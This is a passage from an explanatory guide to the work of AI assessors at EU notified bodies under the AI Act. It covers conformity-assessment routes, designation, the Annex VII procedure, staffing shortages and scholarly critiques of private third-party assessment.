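# Working as an AI assessor at a notified body under the EU AI Act

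## What notified bodies do under the AI Act

A notified body is an independent organisation that a European Union (EU) state has authorised to check certain products against EU law before they go on sale. Most are private companies. Well-known ones include the German TÜV companies, DEKRA, and BSI, the British standards organisation. Notified bodies have long examined medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, also has them assess some high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems are those the Act subjects to its strictest product requirements, either because of how they are used or because they form part of a regulated product. A notified body's assessors are the auditors and technical reviewers who examine the products.

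### The product-safety model behind the Act

Under EU product law, legislators write requirements in general terms, and European standards organisations turn them into detailed technical standards. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The company then carries out a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether the product meets the requirements, and puts the CE marking on the product. For most goods the manufacturer does this alone, but for riskier ones it must bring in a notified body, which it normally chooses and pays itself. This is one of critics' objections to the system. The state generally does not check individual products before sale. It supervises the notified bodies, and its market surveillance authorities look for unsafe products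 after they go on sale.

The AI Act applies this model to software. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, and the deployer as whoever uses it. A conformity assessment must show whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

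A company might sell a face-identification system to a private football stadium. Cameras above the entrances film the crowd, software compares each face with a list of people the club has banned, and a match alerts a steward. This is remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A turnstile that only compared a season-ticket holder's face with their own stored photograph would perform biometric verification, a one-to-one check that the Act regulates less strictly. A certificate under the AI Act would not settle whether data protection law lets the stadium film its visitors in this way.

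### Which AI systems go to a notified body

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote its paragraph on regulated products and postponed the high-risk rules. The other paragraphs stayed as they were, and the European Commission's *Article 43* page reproduces them. The result looks like this:

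| AI system | Who carries out the assessment | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | A notified body, under Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied them | The provider itself or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
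| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product law names | 2 August 2028 |

Whether the provider of a biometric system must use a notified body depends on technical standards. It must use one if there are neither harmonised standards nor common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt as a substitute. It must also use one if it has not applied existing harmonised standards in full, or has not applied available common specifications. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs a notified body only for the restricted part. In all other cases, the provider may choose internal control and assess its own system under Annex VI.

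Internal control is the only procedure for the remaining uses in Annex III, even when the decision has serious consequences for a job applicant or student. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to these uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have adequate capacity, so a shortage of assessors is a legal reason not to extend the procedure.

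If the stadium's supplier sold its software to a police force, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, and the Annex VII procedure applied, a market surveillance authority would act as the notified body instead of a private company. For EU institutions, that authority is the European Data Protection Supervisor. This rule appears in the paragraph on biometric systems and applies only to them. Police and migration tools elsewhere in Annex III go through internal control, like the other systems listed there.

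AI in a regulated product goes through the assessment procedure in that product's law, which also covers the AI requirements. An assessor who reviews a diagnostic device under the medical-device rules reviews its software against the AI Act in the same assessment. Article 43 already gave these assessors the Annex VII powers over datasets, tests and models before July 2026. The European Union has now added review and periodic surveillance of the provider's quality management system. It also clarified that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require third-party assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer that has followed harmonised standards do without a notified body. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can still do so, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. A system that falls under both a product law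 and Annex III follows the product law's procedure.

Machinery has left this group because the amending law moved it from Section A of Annex I to Section B, whose products fall under only a handful of the Act's articles. The Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. An assessor who examines an AI safety component in an industrial robot may then check much the same things, but under another law and another designation. Medical devices could leave the group too. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the German testing companies' association, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) of a "sector exit" from the AI Act through the reform of the medical-device rules. The association has an interest because its members sell these assessments, but the machinery precedent makes the warning credible.

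The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, and notified bodies do not assess the models themselves. The two regimes overlap when one company, or one group of companies, makes both the model and a high-risk system built on it. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment but must entrust the work to notified bodies. They act on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them directly. This arrangement excludes regulated products, so it mainly concerns biometrics. If the stadium's supplier had built its software on its own general-purpose model, the supplier would apply to the Commission.

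The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the legislators postponed them to these dates, citing delays in standards and national preparations. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the supplier lawfully sells the first unit of its face-identification system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without a certificate until then, which gives it an incentive to sell one early. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

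### Accreditation, designation and codes

An organisation that wants this work usually starts by getting accredited, which means that a national accreditation body has formally found it competent and impartial. Accreditation is recognised across borders. When the French accreditation body COFRAC accredited a small biometrics laboratory, Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* noted that EU rules provide for mutual recognition of such laboratories' assessments.

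The Dutch accreditation council acted early on the AI Act. DEKRA (2026) announced on 10 March that the council had accredited it for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by their biometric data. Two weeks later, BSI (2026) reported a temporary accreditation for the same three uses. DEKRA described itself as "now authorized" to conduct conformity assessments, which overstates what accreditation allows. Accreditation supports an application for designation, the official act that makes an organisation a notified body for stated types of AI system. An organisation gains the power to assess biometric systems under the Act when it is designated.

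Designation is the job of the notifying authority, a national authority that examines the applicant, checks among other things that its staff are independent of the companies they assess, and goes on monitoring it afterwards. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. Since July 2026 the notification has had to specify the organisation's scope in codes from a new Annex XIV:

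- AIP codes stand for AI in regulated products, one for each product law in Section A of Annex I. They run from AIP 0102 to AIP 0112, and the missing AIP 0101 is the place that machinery would have had.
- AIB codes stand for biometric systems: AIB 0201 for remote identification, AIB 0202 for categorisation, AIB 0203 for emotion recognition.
- AIH codes describe the technology. AIH 0101 covers rule-based and search systems. AIH 0201 to 0205 cover machine learning on structured data, on signals and audio, on text, on images and video, and in systems that learn from their environment. AIH 0301 is generative AI, and AIH 0401 takes in emerging technologies, including agentic AI.

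The stadium system is classified as AIB 0201 combined with AIH 0204, remote identification from images and video. A notified body with voice analysis experts and a designation for AIH 0202 could not assess it on that basis.

Organisations that are already notified bodies under a product law can be designated under the AI Act more easily. Where that law provides for it, they can file one application and go through one assessment for both laws, and a body with several product designations has to apply only once under the AI Act. In the meantime, they may assess AI in the products they are designated for if an authority has already checked them against the AI Act's rules on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

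The preamble of the amending law describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the article itself contains only the deadline for applications. The rules for AI in products begin six months after that deadline. The text does not make clear what a body may do in August 2028 if its application is still pending. This matters because *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, put the likely start of designation procedures in early 2027.

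### The Annex VII procedure

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out what happens once the stadium's supplier goes to a notified body. The supplier files two applications.

One application concerns the supplier's quality management system, the written procedures it follows to design, test, document and monitor its AI systems. The supplier lists every AI system covered by these procedures and provides the technical documentation for each. It describes how it keeps the procedures adequate and effective. It also declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, presumably to stop suppliers from applying to several and using the most favourable decision. The assessor then compares the procedures with Article 17 of the Act, checking, for example, who decides that a new version of the matching software is ready for release and what happens when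 a stadium reports that stewards stopped the wrong person. The notified body sends the supplier a decision with its reasons.

The other application concerns the face-identification system itself, and most of it is technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The assessor checks the documentation against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. A supplier that already complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can rely on that compliance for the cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration under that law covers them.

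Reading the documentation is often not enough, so the annex gives the assessor stronger powers in stages. Where relevant, and as far as the task requires, the supplier must give the assessor full access to its training, validation and testing datasets, remotely if appropriate. For the stadium, an assessor would want to know whether the face images resemble a football crowd, with people of all ages and skin colours, in caps and scarves, half turned away, under floodlights.

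The assessor can also ask for more evidence or more tests. If the supplier measured its error rates only in daylight, for example, the assessor can require a trial at an evening match. If the supplier's tests still do not satisfy the notified body, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, for instance by running its own set of faces through the software and counting the false alarms. The annex does not specify a number of test images or a maximum error rate, so what counts as adequate depends largely on each notified body's judgment. The German electrotechnical association VDE describes a planned standard, prEN 18285, that would set out assessment phases and the types of evidence for each requirement, so that different notified bodies reach consistent results.

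The notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity, it has exhausted all other reasonable means and found them insufficient, and it makes a reasoned request. Intellectual property and trade secret law still applies. In an ordinary case, the assessor of the stadium system would submit images and look at the matches it returns, without examining the neural network.

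If the system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The certificate identifies the system, gives the conclusions of the assessment and states any conditions for its validity, such as a minimum camera resolution. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the failure lies in the training data, the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the supplier has to retrain the system before applying again, which is probably expensive for a company that has already spent months on training.

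After issuing a certificate, the notified body carries out periodic audits to check whether the supplier still follows its approved procedures, and gives it a report each time. Assessors may enter the premises where the supplier designs, develops and tests its systems, and may test a certified system again.

The supplier must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Changes to the quality management system, or to the list of AI systems under it, need a similar review. Because software changes constantly, this could become a large part of the work. Under Article 43, changes to a system that goes on learning after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and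 documented them at the initial assessment. This exception might cover a routine adjustment of the matching threshold, but it would not cover having the cameras infer which visitors intend to start a fight. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, so that change would need a new assessment by a notified body with code AIB 0203.

### What changes once the standards exist

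The stadium's supplier needs a notified body today because the harmonised standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had cited one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, and the rest were still in development.

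That standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. Applying the standard does not free the supplier from the notified body, because Article 43 concerns standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. The supplier can expect an easier review of its procedures, but it still has to submit the face-identification system itself.

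If CEN and CENELEC finish the remaining standards, the Commission cites them without restriction, and the supplier applies every one in full, the supplier may choose internal control. It then checks its own documentation and quality management system and can sell to the stadium without involving a notified body. If it departs from the standard on data quality because its own method suits crowds better, it must use the Annex VII procedure. If the Commission cites the accuracy standard with a restriction, the notified body examines only the restricted part. A supplier with a free choice might still pay for an outside certificate because the stadium's lawyers want one, and an assessor who works only on biometric systems would depend on enough suppliers making that commercial decision.

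## Skills, entry routes and the shortage of assessors

### What the law and the standards ask for

The AI Act doesn't require assessors to hold a particular degree, licence or personal certificate. It makes their employer responsible for having competent staff. According to paragraph 11 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* page, on a European Commission website, a notified body must have enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience and knowledge of the relevant types of AI system, of data and data computing, and of the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It may use outside experts, but its own staff must be competent to evaluate their work.

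Staff who assess medical devices do not automatically meet this rule, as BSI (2026) pointed out in a position paper on the Digital Omnibus. The paper lists topics that device assessments do not fully cover, and the list can serve as a rough syllabus: testing and validating datasets, data governance, bias, AI logs, human oversight, and monitoring a system throughout its life. The Commission had proposed dropping dataset testing for AI in regulated products, which would have made retraining easier, but BSI objected and the final law kept the testing. BSI also counts legal staff among the new requirements, so notified bodies have a reason to hire lawyers too.

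National accreditation bodies judge competence against international standards. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to organisations that certify products, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 to those that audit management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and covers bodies that certify AI management systems under the voluntary standard ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2025). It has separate clauses for generic and specific technical competence, and others on how staff demonstrate their knowledge and experience and on the use of external experts (ISO/IEC, 2025). It does not govern the AI Act procedure, but it could be a starting point for anyone who wants to know what an accreditation body will look for in an AI auditor.

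### The auditor, the technical reviewer and the decision-maker

A quality-system auditor works mostly with people and records. At the company that sells the stadium its face-identification system, the auditor might pick a recent software release, ask who approved it, and trace the approval back through test reports and change requests to see whether the company followed its procedures. This takes interviewing skill and patience more than mathematics, though a supplier could easily mislead an auditor who doesn't know the difference between training data and test data.

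The technical reviewer examines the system itself. For example, the reviewer checks whether the supplier calculated its error rates on people who were absent from the training data, whether false matches cluster in one age group or skin colour, and whether the matching threshold in the test report is the one the supplier ships. This requires enough knowledge of statistics and machine learning to answer such questions and, in many cases, to write the test code. The reviewer must also write clearly, because the notified body must give detailed reasons when it refuses a certificate.

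Someone else then reads the file and decides whether to issue the certificate. Under both ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17021-1, the people who carried out the evaluation can't make that decision. In a small organisation one person might both audit and review, but that person can't also approve the result. The decision is a job for experienced staff rather than new entrants.

The AI Act sets no minimum years of experience for assessors, but the EU's Medical Device Regulation does. Its Annex VII requires auditors and product reviewers to have a relevant degree and four years' professional experience in healthcare products or related activities, such as manufacturing, auditing or research. Reviewers must have spent two of those years on the technology or scientific questions under assessment, and auditors must have spent two in quality management. These minimums also apply to anyone who reviews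 AI in medical devices, so a new machine learning graduate cannot do such reviews straight away. The annex also requires the person with final responsibility for certification decisions to be an employee of the notified body.

### How people get in

BSI and TÜV SÜD described their recruiting and training at a May 2025 conference in Brussels run by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. According to RAPS's *Euro Convergence* (2025), Sarah Mathew, BSI's AI regulatory lead, said the company had been building capacity since March 2021, partly by recruiting AI experts to become technical reviewers, and was also improving its ability to audit algorithms. Marco Caproni, head of software product assessment at TÜV SÜD, said his company hired software and AI specialists and then trained them in medical devices. It was also training its existing assessment staff.

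An assessor can start as an engineer and learn the regulation on the job, or start as an experienced device auditor and learn AI. Both companies looked outside for AI specialists, which suggests that they find the regulatory part easier to teach. A commercial course for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors may help a candidate for an auditing job, but the certificate has no legal weight under the AI Act. For a reviewer's job, experience building and testing models on the right kind of data is closer to what paragraph 11 describes.

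On pay, Mathew said only that data scientists and machine-learning experts were "very expensive", more so in the United States. He expected costs to rise because BSI has to compete with other companies for them. Notified bodies pay salaries out of assessment fees, so they probably can't pay as much as the large AI companies.

### What the independence rules forbid

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. Paragraph 5 extends the rule to top management and assessors. They may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent anyone who is. They also may not do anything that could compromise their judgement in the assessments they are authorised to make, particularly consultancy. A notified body may still use assessed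 systems that it needs for its own operations, and people may use them privately. Paragraph 6 requires the body to document and apply procedures that protect its impartiality.

The ban on consultancy limits what an assessor can tell a supplier. An assessor may tell the stadium's supplier that its test images contain too few people in hats, because the notified body must give the supplier its reasons. Designing a better image collection for the supplier would be consultancy, and the assessor would later be judging their own work, so the supplier has to get this help elsewhere. A freelancer who prepares companies for the AI Act for a living would have to give up that business to become an assessor.

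Past work for an AI company does not disqualify anyone, because Article 31 restricts what assessors do while they hold the job. An engineer can leave a face-recognition company for a notified body, but can't keep a part-time contract with the old employer or one of its rivals. Shares in the old employer would probably be a problem too. The Medical Device Regulation bars new staff from assessing a former employer or consultancy client for three years. Article 31 sets no such period, so under the AI Act alone the notified body has to set any waiting period in its impartiality procedures.

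The article does not restrict where an assessor goes next. Staff must keep secret whatever they learn in an assessment, except from the notifying authority, so an assessor who joins a competitor of the stadium's supplier may not share what the supplier's test data revealed. The assessor can still use general knowledge of how an assessment goes. Providers preparing for their first certificate will want people with that knowledge, so notified bodies may well lose some of the specialists they have trained.

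### How strong is the evidence of a shortage?

Reports of a shortage mix up the claim that too few organisations will seek designation with the claim that these organisations can't find enough qualified people. Only the second claim directly suggests that there are vacancies.

The best-known figure counts organisations. Koen Cobbaert of Philips, who moderated the RAPS panel, cited Team-NB as saying that only 20 of its 44 members were interested in designation under the AI Act. He took this as hesitation and expected the field to consolidate. Manufacturers have reason to worry, since they would like one notified body to handle both the device and its AI. For job-seekers, it may only mean that the work ends up with fewer, larger employers. The figure predates the July 2026 amendment, which obliges device bodies that assess AI to apply, so some of the other 24 may have changed their minds.

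Most of the evidence on staffing comes from employers. Mathew put recruiting competent staff second among BSI's difficulties, after the lack of guidance on how the Act would work. In October 2025 Team-NB's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* warned the Commission that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the Act. According to the letter, the workload grows because providers submit incomplete documentation, and each gap leads to another round of review that takes up specialists' time. Team-NB also complains that keeping specialists qualified, as the law requires, costs notified bodies considerably more than before.

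The letter gives no vacancy numbers or waiting times. It asks the Commission to consider compensating notified bodies for extra costs and questions whether the qualification rules need to be so detailed, so the senders had an interest in describing the problem as serious. Taylor (2025) summarised the letter in the trade publication *Euro Roundup* but added no independent evidence. Still, two large competitors said publicly that they were hiring AI specialists, and a company has little to gain by telling its customers that it struggles to find staff. The recruiting difficulty is probably real, but nobody has shown how many jobs it affects.

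Hiring might lag behind need, according to BSI's position paper, because a notified body has to pay for experts long before it can charge for assessments under the Act. BSI warned that prolonged uncertainty about the dates discourages this investment and asked for fixed dates, which the legislators then set. That removes one reason to wait, but a company that expects its first AI Act certificates in 2028 might still not need a full team in 2026.

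### Designation delays and the current count

Notified bodies also depend on their governments. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, only nine of the 27 had named both: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Twelve had partly done so, and six had named neither.

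The delays affected the countries where some of the largest notified bodies are based. DEKRA and BSI hold Dutch accreditations for biometric systems, but in June the Netherlands had only a draft law from April. Germany, home of most of the TÜV companies, was also still legislating. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* noted that the upper house, the Bundesrat, cleared the implementing law in July. *Notification*, from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, had already explained that the authorities which notify bodies under existing product laws would also do so under the AI Act, unless legislators decided otherwise. Using the existing authorities should save some time.

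As of early December 2026, probably no bodies, or very few, have been designated under the AI Act. In May, Team-NB estimated an early 2027 start because the EU and the member states must first adopt implementing acts. The association was writing about medical devices, and a country with its authorities in place could have moved sooner on biometrics. Job applicants can use NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, to check whether a prospective employer has been designated.

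The Medical Device Regulation gives some idea of how long designation may take. Organisations could apply for designation under it from 26 November 2017, and the first, BSI's British arm, obtained it about fourteen months later, in January 2019. About twenty more had followed by May 2021, when the regulation took effect. If the designation process for AI began in January 2027 and went at the same pace, the first designation would come around March 2028, three months after the rules for biometric systems start to apply and five months before those for AI in products do.

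Designation may be faster under the AI Act than it was for medical devices, because the Act does not require joint assessments by experts from the Commission and several member states. Other member states and the Commission have two weeks to object to a body that has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it has none. However, BSI doubts that existing device bodies can make full use of their interim power to assess AI, because authorities could not have checked their staff for AI Act skills before the Act existed.

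Team-NB expects bottlenecks towards the end of the transition period, and thinks that late standards will make each assessment more complex. A newly qualified assessor might then be in great demand for a year or two. But legislators responded to the bottleneck in medical devices by extending the transition to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would reform the device rules, explains that they did so because notified bodies' limited capacity and manufacturers' poor preparation threatened supplies of critical devices. Legislators have already postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules once, and a shortage of assessors could lead them to do so again.

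### Why demand may stay small

Even without further delay, most of the listed uses require only internal control, not a notified body, and complete standards could make internal control sufficient for biometric systems too. Regulated products are therefore the main source of compulsory work, and medical devices are probably the most important of these for AI.

Medical devices may now leave the Act's direct scope. Their manufacturers lobbied for this during the Digital Omnibus negotiations and lost. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from the European industry association MedTech Europe, reported that industrial AI had won an exemption after pressure from Germany and that medical devices had not. The Commission's device reform gives manufacturers another chance, because it would also amend the list of product laws in the AI Act. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3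 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote later that month. Parliament and the member states must then agree on a final text.

The two sides disagree about how much assessment would remain. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and the association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without adding a useful check for patients. On this view, the AI requirements would move into the device rules and notified bodies would still examine them. After the committee vote,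 the TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients.

Both associations are defending their members' financial interests. For someone choosing a career, the future of device assessments matters more than which law contains the AI requirements. If the requirements move to another law unchanged, a reviewer who knows both AI and medical devices would do much the same job without needing an employer designated under the AI Act. But the reform would reduce the amount of device work. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists relaxed classification rules for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification among its best-known changes. Lower risk classes can mean that fewer products need a notified body, and recertification has given notified bodies regular repeat business. Someone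 who knows only the AI Act procedure would be in a much weaker position than someone who can also assess devices.

### Voluntary certification

Work that does not depend on designation already exists. Any organisation that provides, develops or uses AI can ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, so potential clients far outnumber the makers of high-risk systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) calls this a new certification market. ISO/IEC 42006 sets binding rules on audit time, so a certification body can estimate how many auditor days a client will need and plan hiring. Some companies also run their own schemes. In September 2026, TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) advertised TRUSTIFAI as an independent AI certification that companies could obtain straight away.

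Demand for ISO/IEC 42001 certification depends on customers. A hospital or bank might require a certificate from its software supplier, and might drop the requirement when budgets shrink. The certificate does not replace the AI Act procedure, because it covers how an organisation manages its AI and does not show that a particular system meets Articles 8 to 15. Certification audits are more useful experience for quality-system auditors, who can practise most of their skills on them now, than for technical reviewers, who need datasets and models to test. Reviewers can prepare better by working on the medical devices with AI components that notified bodies already certify under the device rules.

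## Three views of what third-party assessment achieves

People who know notified bodies well disagree about whether the bodies' assessments make AI safer. The testing industry presents the work as real oversight, while many legal scholars see it as paperwork that private companies do for paying clients. Some researchers on advanced AI want independent auditing, but mainly of the most capable models, which notified bodies do not assess. These views overlap, since critics of the present system often want more outside assessment and the testing companies would like to test the most capable models too.

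### Oversight with the power to refuse

The industry's best argument is that a provider that needs a certificate cannot lawfully sell its system without one. A journalist or academic can criticise the stadium's face-identification system, but a notified body can keep it off the market before it leads a steward to stop the wrong person. The body's assessors can also demand data and tests that the supplier would not show a journalist, and they return for audits after the sale.

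BSI made a similar argument when the Commission proposed to drop dataset testing for AI in regulated products. It warned that without outside scrutiny of the data, bias, gaps and inappropriate use could go undetected in sectors where AI directly affects people's health, safety or rights. The argument is a good one, because a diagnostic program can score well on average and still fail types of patients who are rare in its training data. An assessor who reads only the maker's written procedures would probably miss this.

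In its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2024), the TÜV-Verband says it wants a workable interpretation of the Act with the highest possible level of protection, especially in high-risk fields such as medicine and transport.

Both organisations would earn money from the policies they recommend, which makes them poor judges of how many assessments the public needs. According to the TÜV-Verband's announcement of his election, its president, Dirk Stenkamp, is also chief executive of TÜV NORD. In November 2026, the association's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* presented the TÜV companies' first joint AI certification programme. BSI wanted closer scrutiny of its clients' data but a lighter designation procedure for existing notified bodies like itself. The lighter procedure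 was a reasonable request, because authorities have already checked these bodies' independence, and BSI accepted that they must still prove their competence in AI.

The best reply to the industry is that a power to refuse matters only if assessors use it. Annex VII gives them access to datasets where relevant, so they have much room to decide that a summary is enough. A notified body that refuses a certificate may also lose the client, along with years of audit fees. Article 45 requires notified bodies to inform each other of refusals, which makes it harder for a rejected supplier to get a certificate elsewhere, but a supplier can still start with whichever body has the most lenient reputation. Because few or no bodies have been able to start work under the Act, the industry can't yet point to a dangerous AI system that one of them stopped.

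### Private assessors and private standards

Critics of the system object first to the contract, because the stadium's supplier picks and pays its own assessor. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies with contractual ties to the providers they assess.

The standards are a further problem because private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write those too. Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, argue that these organisations in effect decide what the law means. Providers may devise their own solutions, but the extra cost and legal uncertainty push most of them towards the standards, which neither the European Parliament nor the member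 states can veto. Large international companies can afford to send experts to the committees, whereas civil society groups often attend only as observers. The Act calls for balanced participation, but Berendt and colleagues consider its wording non-binding, and the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before those provisions applied.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius foresaw this when they analysed the Commission's 2021 draft. They wrote that "standardisation is arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur" (quoted in Berendt et al.).

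This matters more for fundamental rights than for pressure vessels. A standard can specify how to measure a face-identification system's false matches for men and women, or for people with light and dark skin. But how large a difference amounts to discrimination is a political and legal question, and a committee that sets a limit in a standard has answered it. An assessor may then check that limit conscientiously without protecting anyone's rights. Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, in their 2024 critique *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?*, doubt that the Act will protect people effectively, because it leaves critical regulatory tasks to providers. Jacobs and colleagues describe it as contentious whether standards can express fundamental rights at all, and cite Smuha and Yeung on that question.

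Finally, outside assessors never review most of the listed uses, although these include hiring, education and access to public services, where people's rights are especially at stake. Berendt and colleagues point out that outsiders, not internal checks, exposed a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam that disproportionately targeted people on low incomes.

As a remedy, the paper proposes that the German government press for a delegated act making third-party audits compulsory for all the listed uses, with repeat audits as systems change and a central register of the results. Academics, journalists and affected communities could act as auditors under this proposal, as could accredited companies. Two of the nine authors work at TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company, and the policy would bring such companies business, so the paper's support for it is not disinterested. The paper acknowledges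 that no outside audit can guarantee a safe system.

The proposal does not solve the problem of standards by itself. If a standard allows an unfair error rate, an independent auditor who applies it will certify systems with that error rate. Berendt and colleagues therefore also call for public money and stronger procedural rights for civil society in standard-setting.

Defenders of notified bodies can fairly reply that the work is not box-ticking, at least for biometric systems. These need a notified body only when standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them, so the assessor of the stadium system has no complete checklist and must judge it against the law's general requirements. But such wide discretion makes the contract with the provider more worrying, because it gives the assessor more room to favour a client.

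Defenders can answer objections to the contract by pointing to the accreditation bodies and notifying authorities that supervise the assessors. Replacing private assessors with civil servants would remove the fee, but governments would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

### Gaps in the procedures themselves

Jacobs and his three co-authors work at the German accreditation body, DAkkS, but do not write on its behalf. They went through the product laws that the AI Act relies on and mapped which assessment procedure applies to each kind of product. Their criticism is unusually detailed, since most critics write about the system as a whole.

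They find that some products avoid high-risk status even when AI makes them more dangerous. AI in a product under Section A of Annex I counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. Legislators wrote most of those laws without AI in mind. If a product was harmless enough for its manufacturer to assess alone, adding an AI safety component usually doesn't change its classification, even if the component increases the danger. According to the Act's preamble, product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI. Some of these laws partly reduce this problem by requiring third-party assessment for certain kinds of software, but most do not.

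Custom-made medical devices are the most troubling case. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into the highest risk class if a wrong decision could kill the patient. But custom-made devices need assessment by a notified body only if they are implanted, so the maker of custom-made software does not need one. The AI in that software then does not count as high-risk, which also exempts the maker from the AI Act's requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this and call for an urgent correction.

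They also worry about what assessors examine. EU product law offers several standard procedures, called modules. Under modules B and C, a notified body examines a specimen of the product and the manufacturer makes sure that later units match it, but nobody has to audit the manufacturer's quality management system. Under module H, the notified body audits the quality management system but does not have to examine the product.

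Either procedure may be adequate for a conventional product, but Jacobs and colleagues argue that an assessor needs both for AI. An assessor learns little from a one-off inspection of a system that keeps learning after sale or whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, so it matters how the company notices and handles unexpected results. However, well-written procedures do not prove that the system works.

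The original AI Act added only tests of the AI system to the product law's procedure. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have replaced them with an audit of the quality management system, and Jacobs and colleagues objected that this would only replace one gap with another. Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the European Union published the final law. Article 43(3) of that law requires both the tests and the audit, so their criticism no longer applies to AI in products that go to a notified body. *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), a law-firm note on the final text, says that manufacturers can still choose between the procedures in their product law. That choice matters less now that the AI Act adds both the tests and the audit to each procedure.

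The other gaps remain. Better examination of high-risk systems does not affect products that were never classified as high-risk. Hiring and education software goes through internal control, which involves a single review of the provider's quality management system and no later surveillance by an assessor to check that the provider still follows its procedures.

Jacobs and colleagues judge the assessors more favourably than the legislators. They conclude that the accreditation standards for notified bodies suit AI well, even though the standards were not written with AI in mind. They also warn providers that a CE marking does not protect them from product liability, which should discourage anyone from buying a certificate solely for legal protection.

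### The case for auditing frontier models

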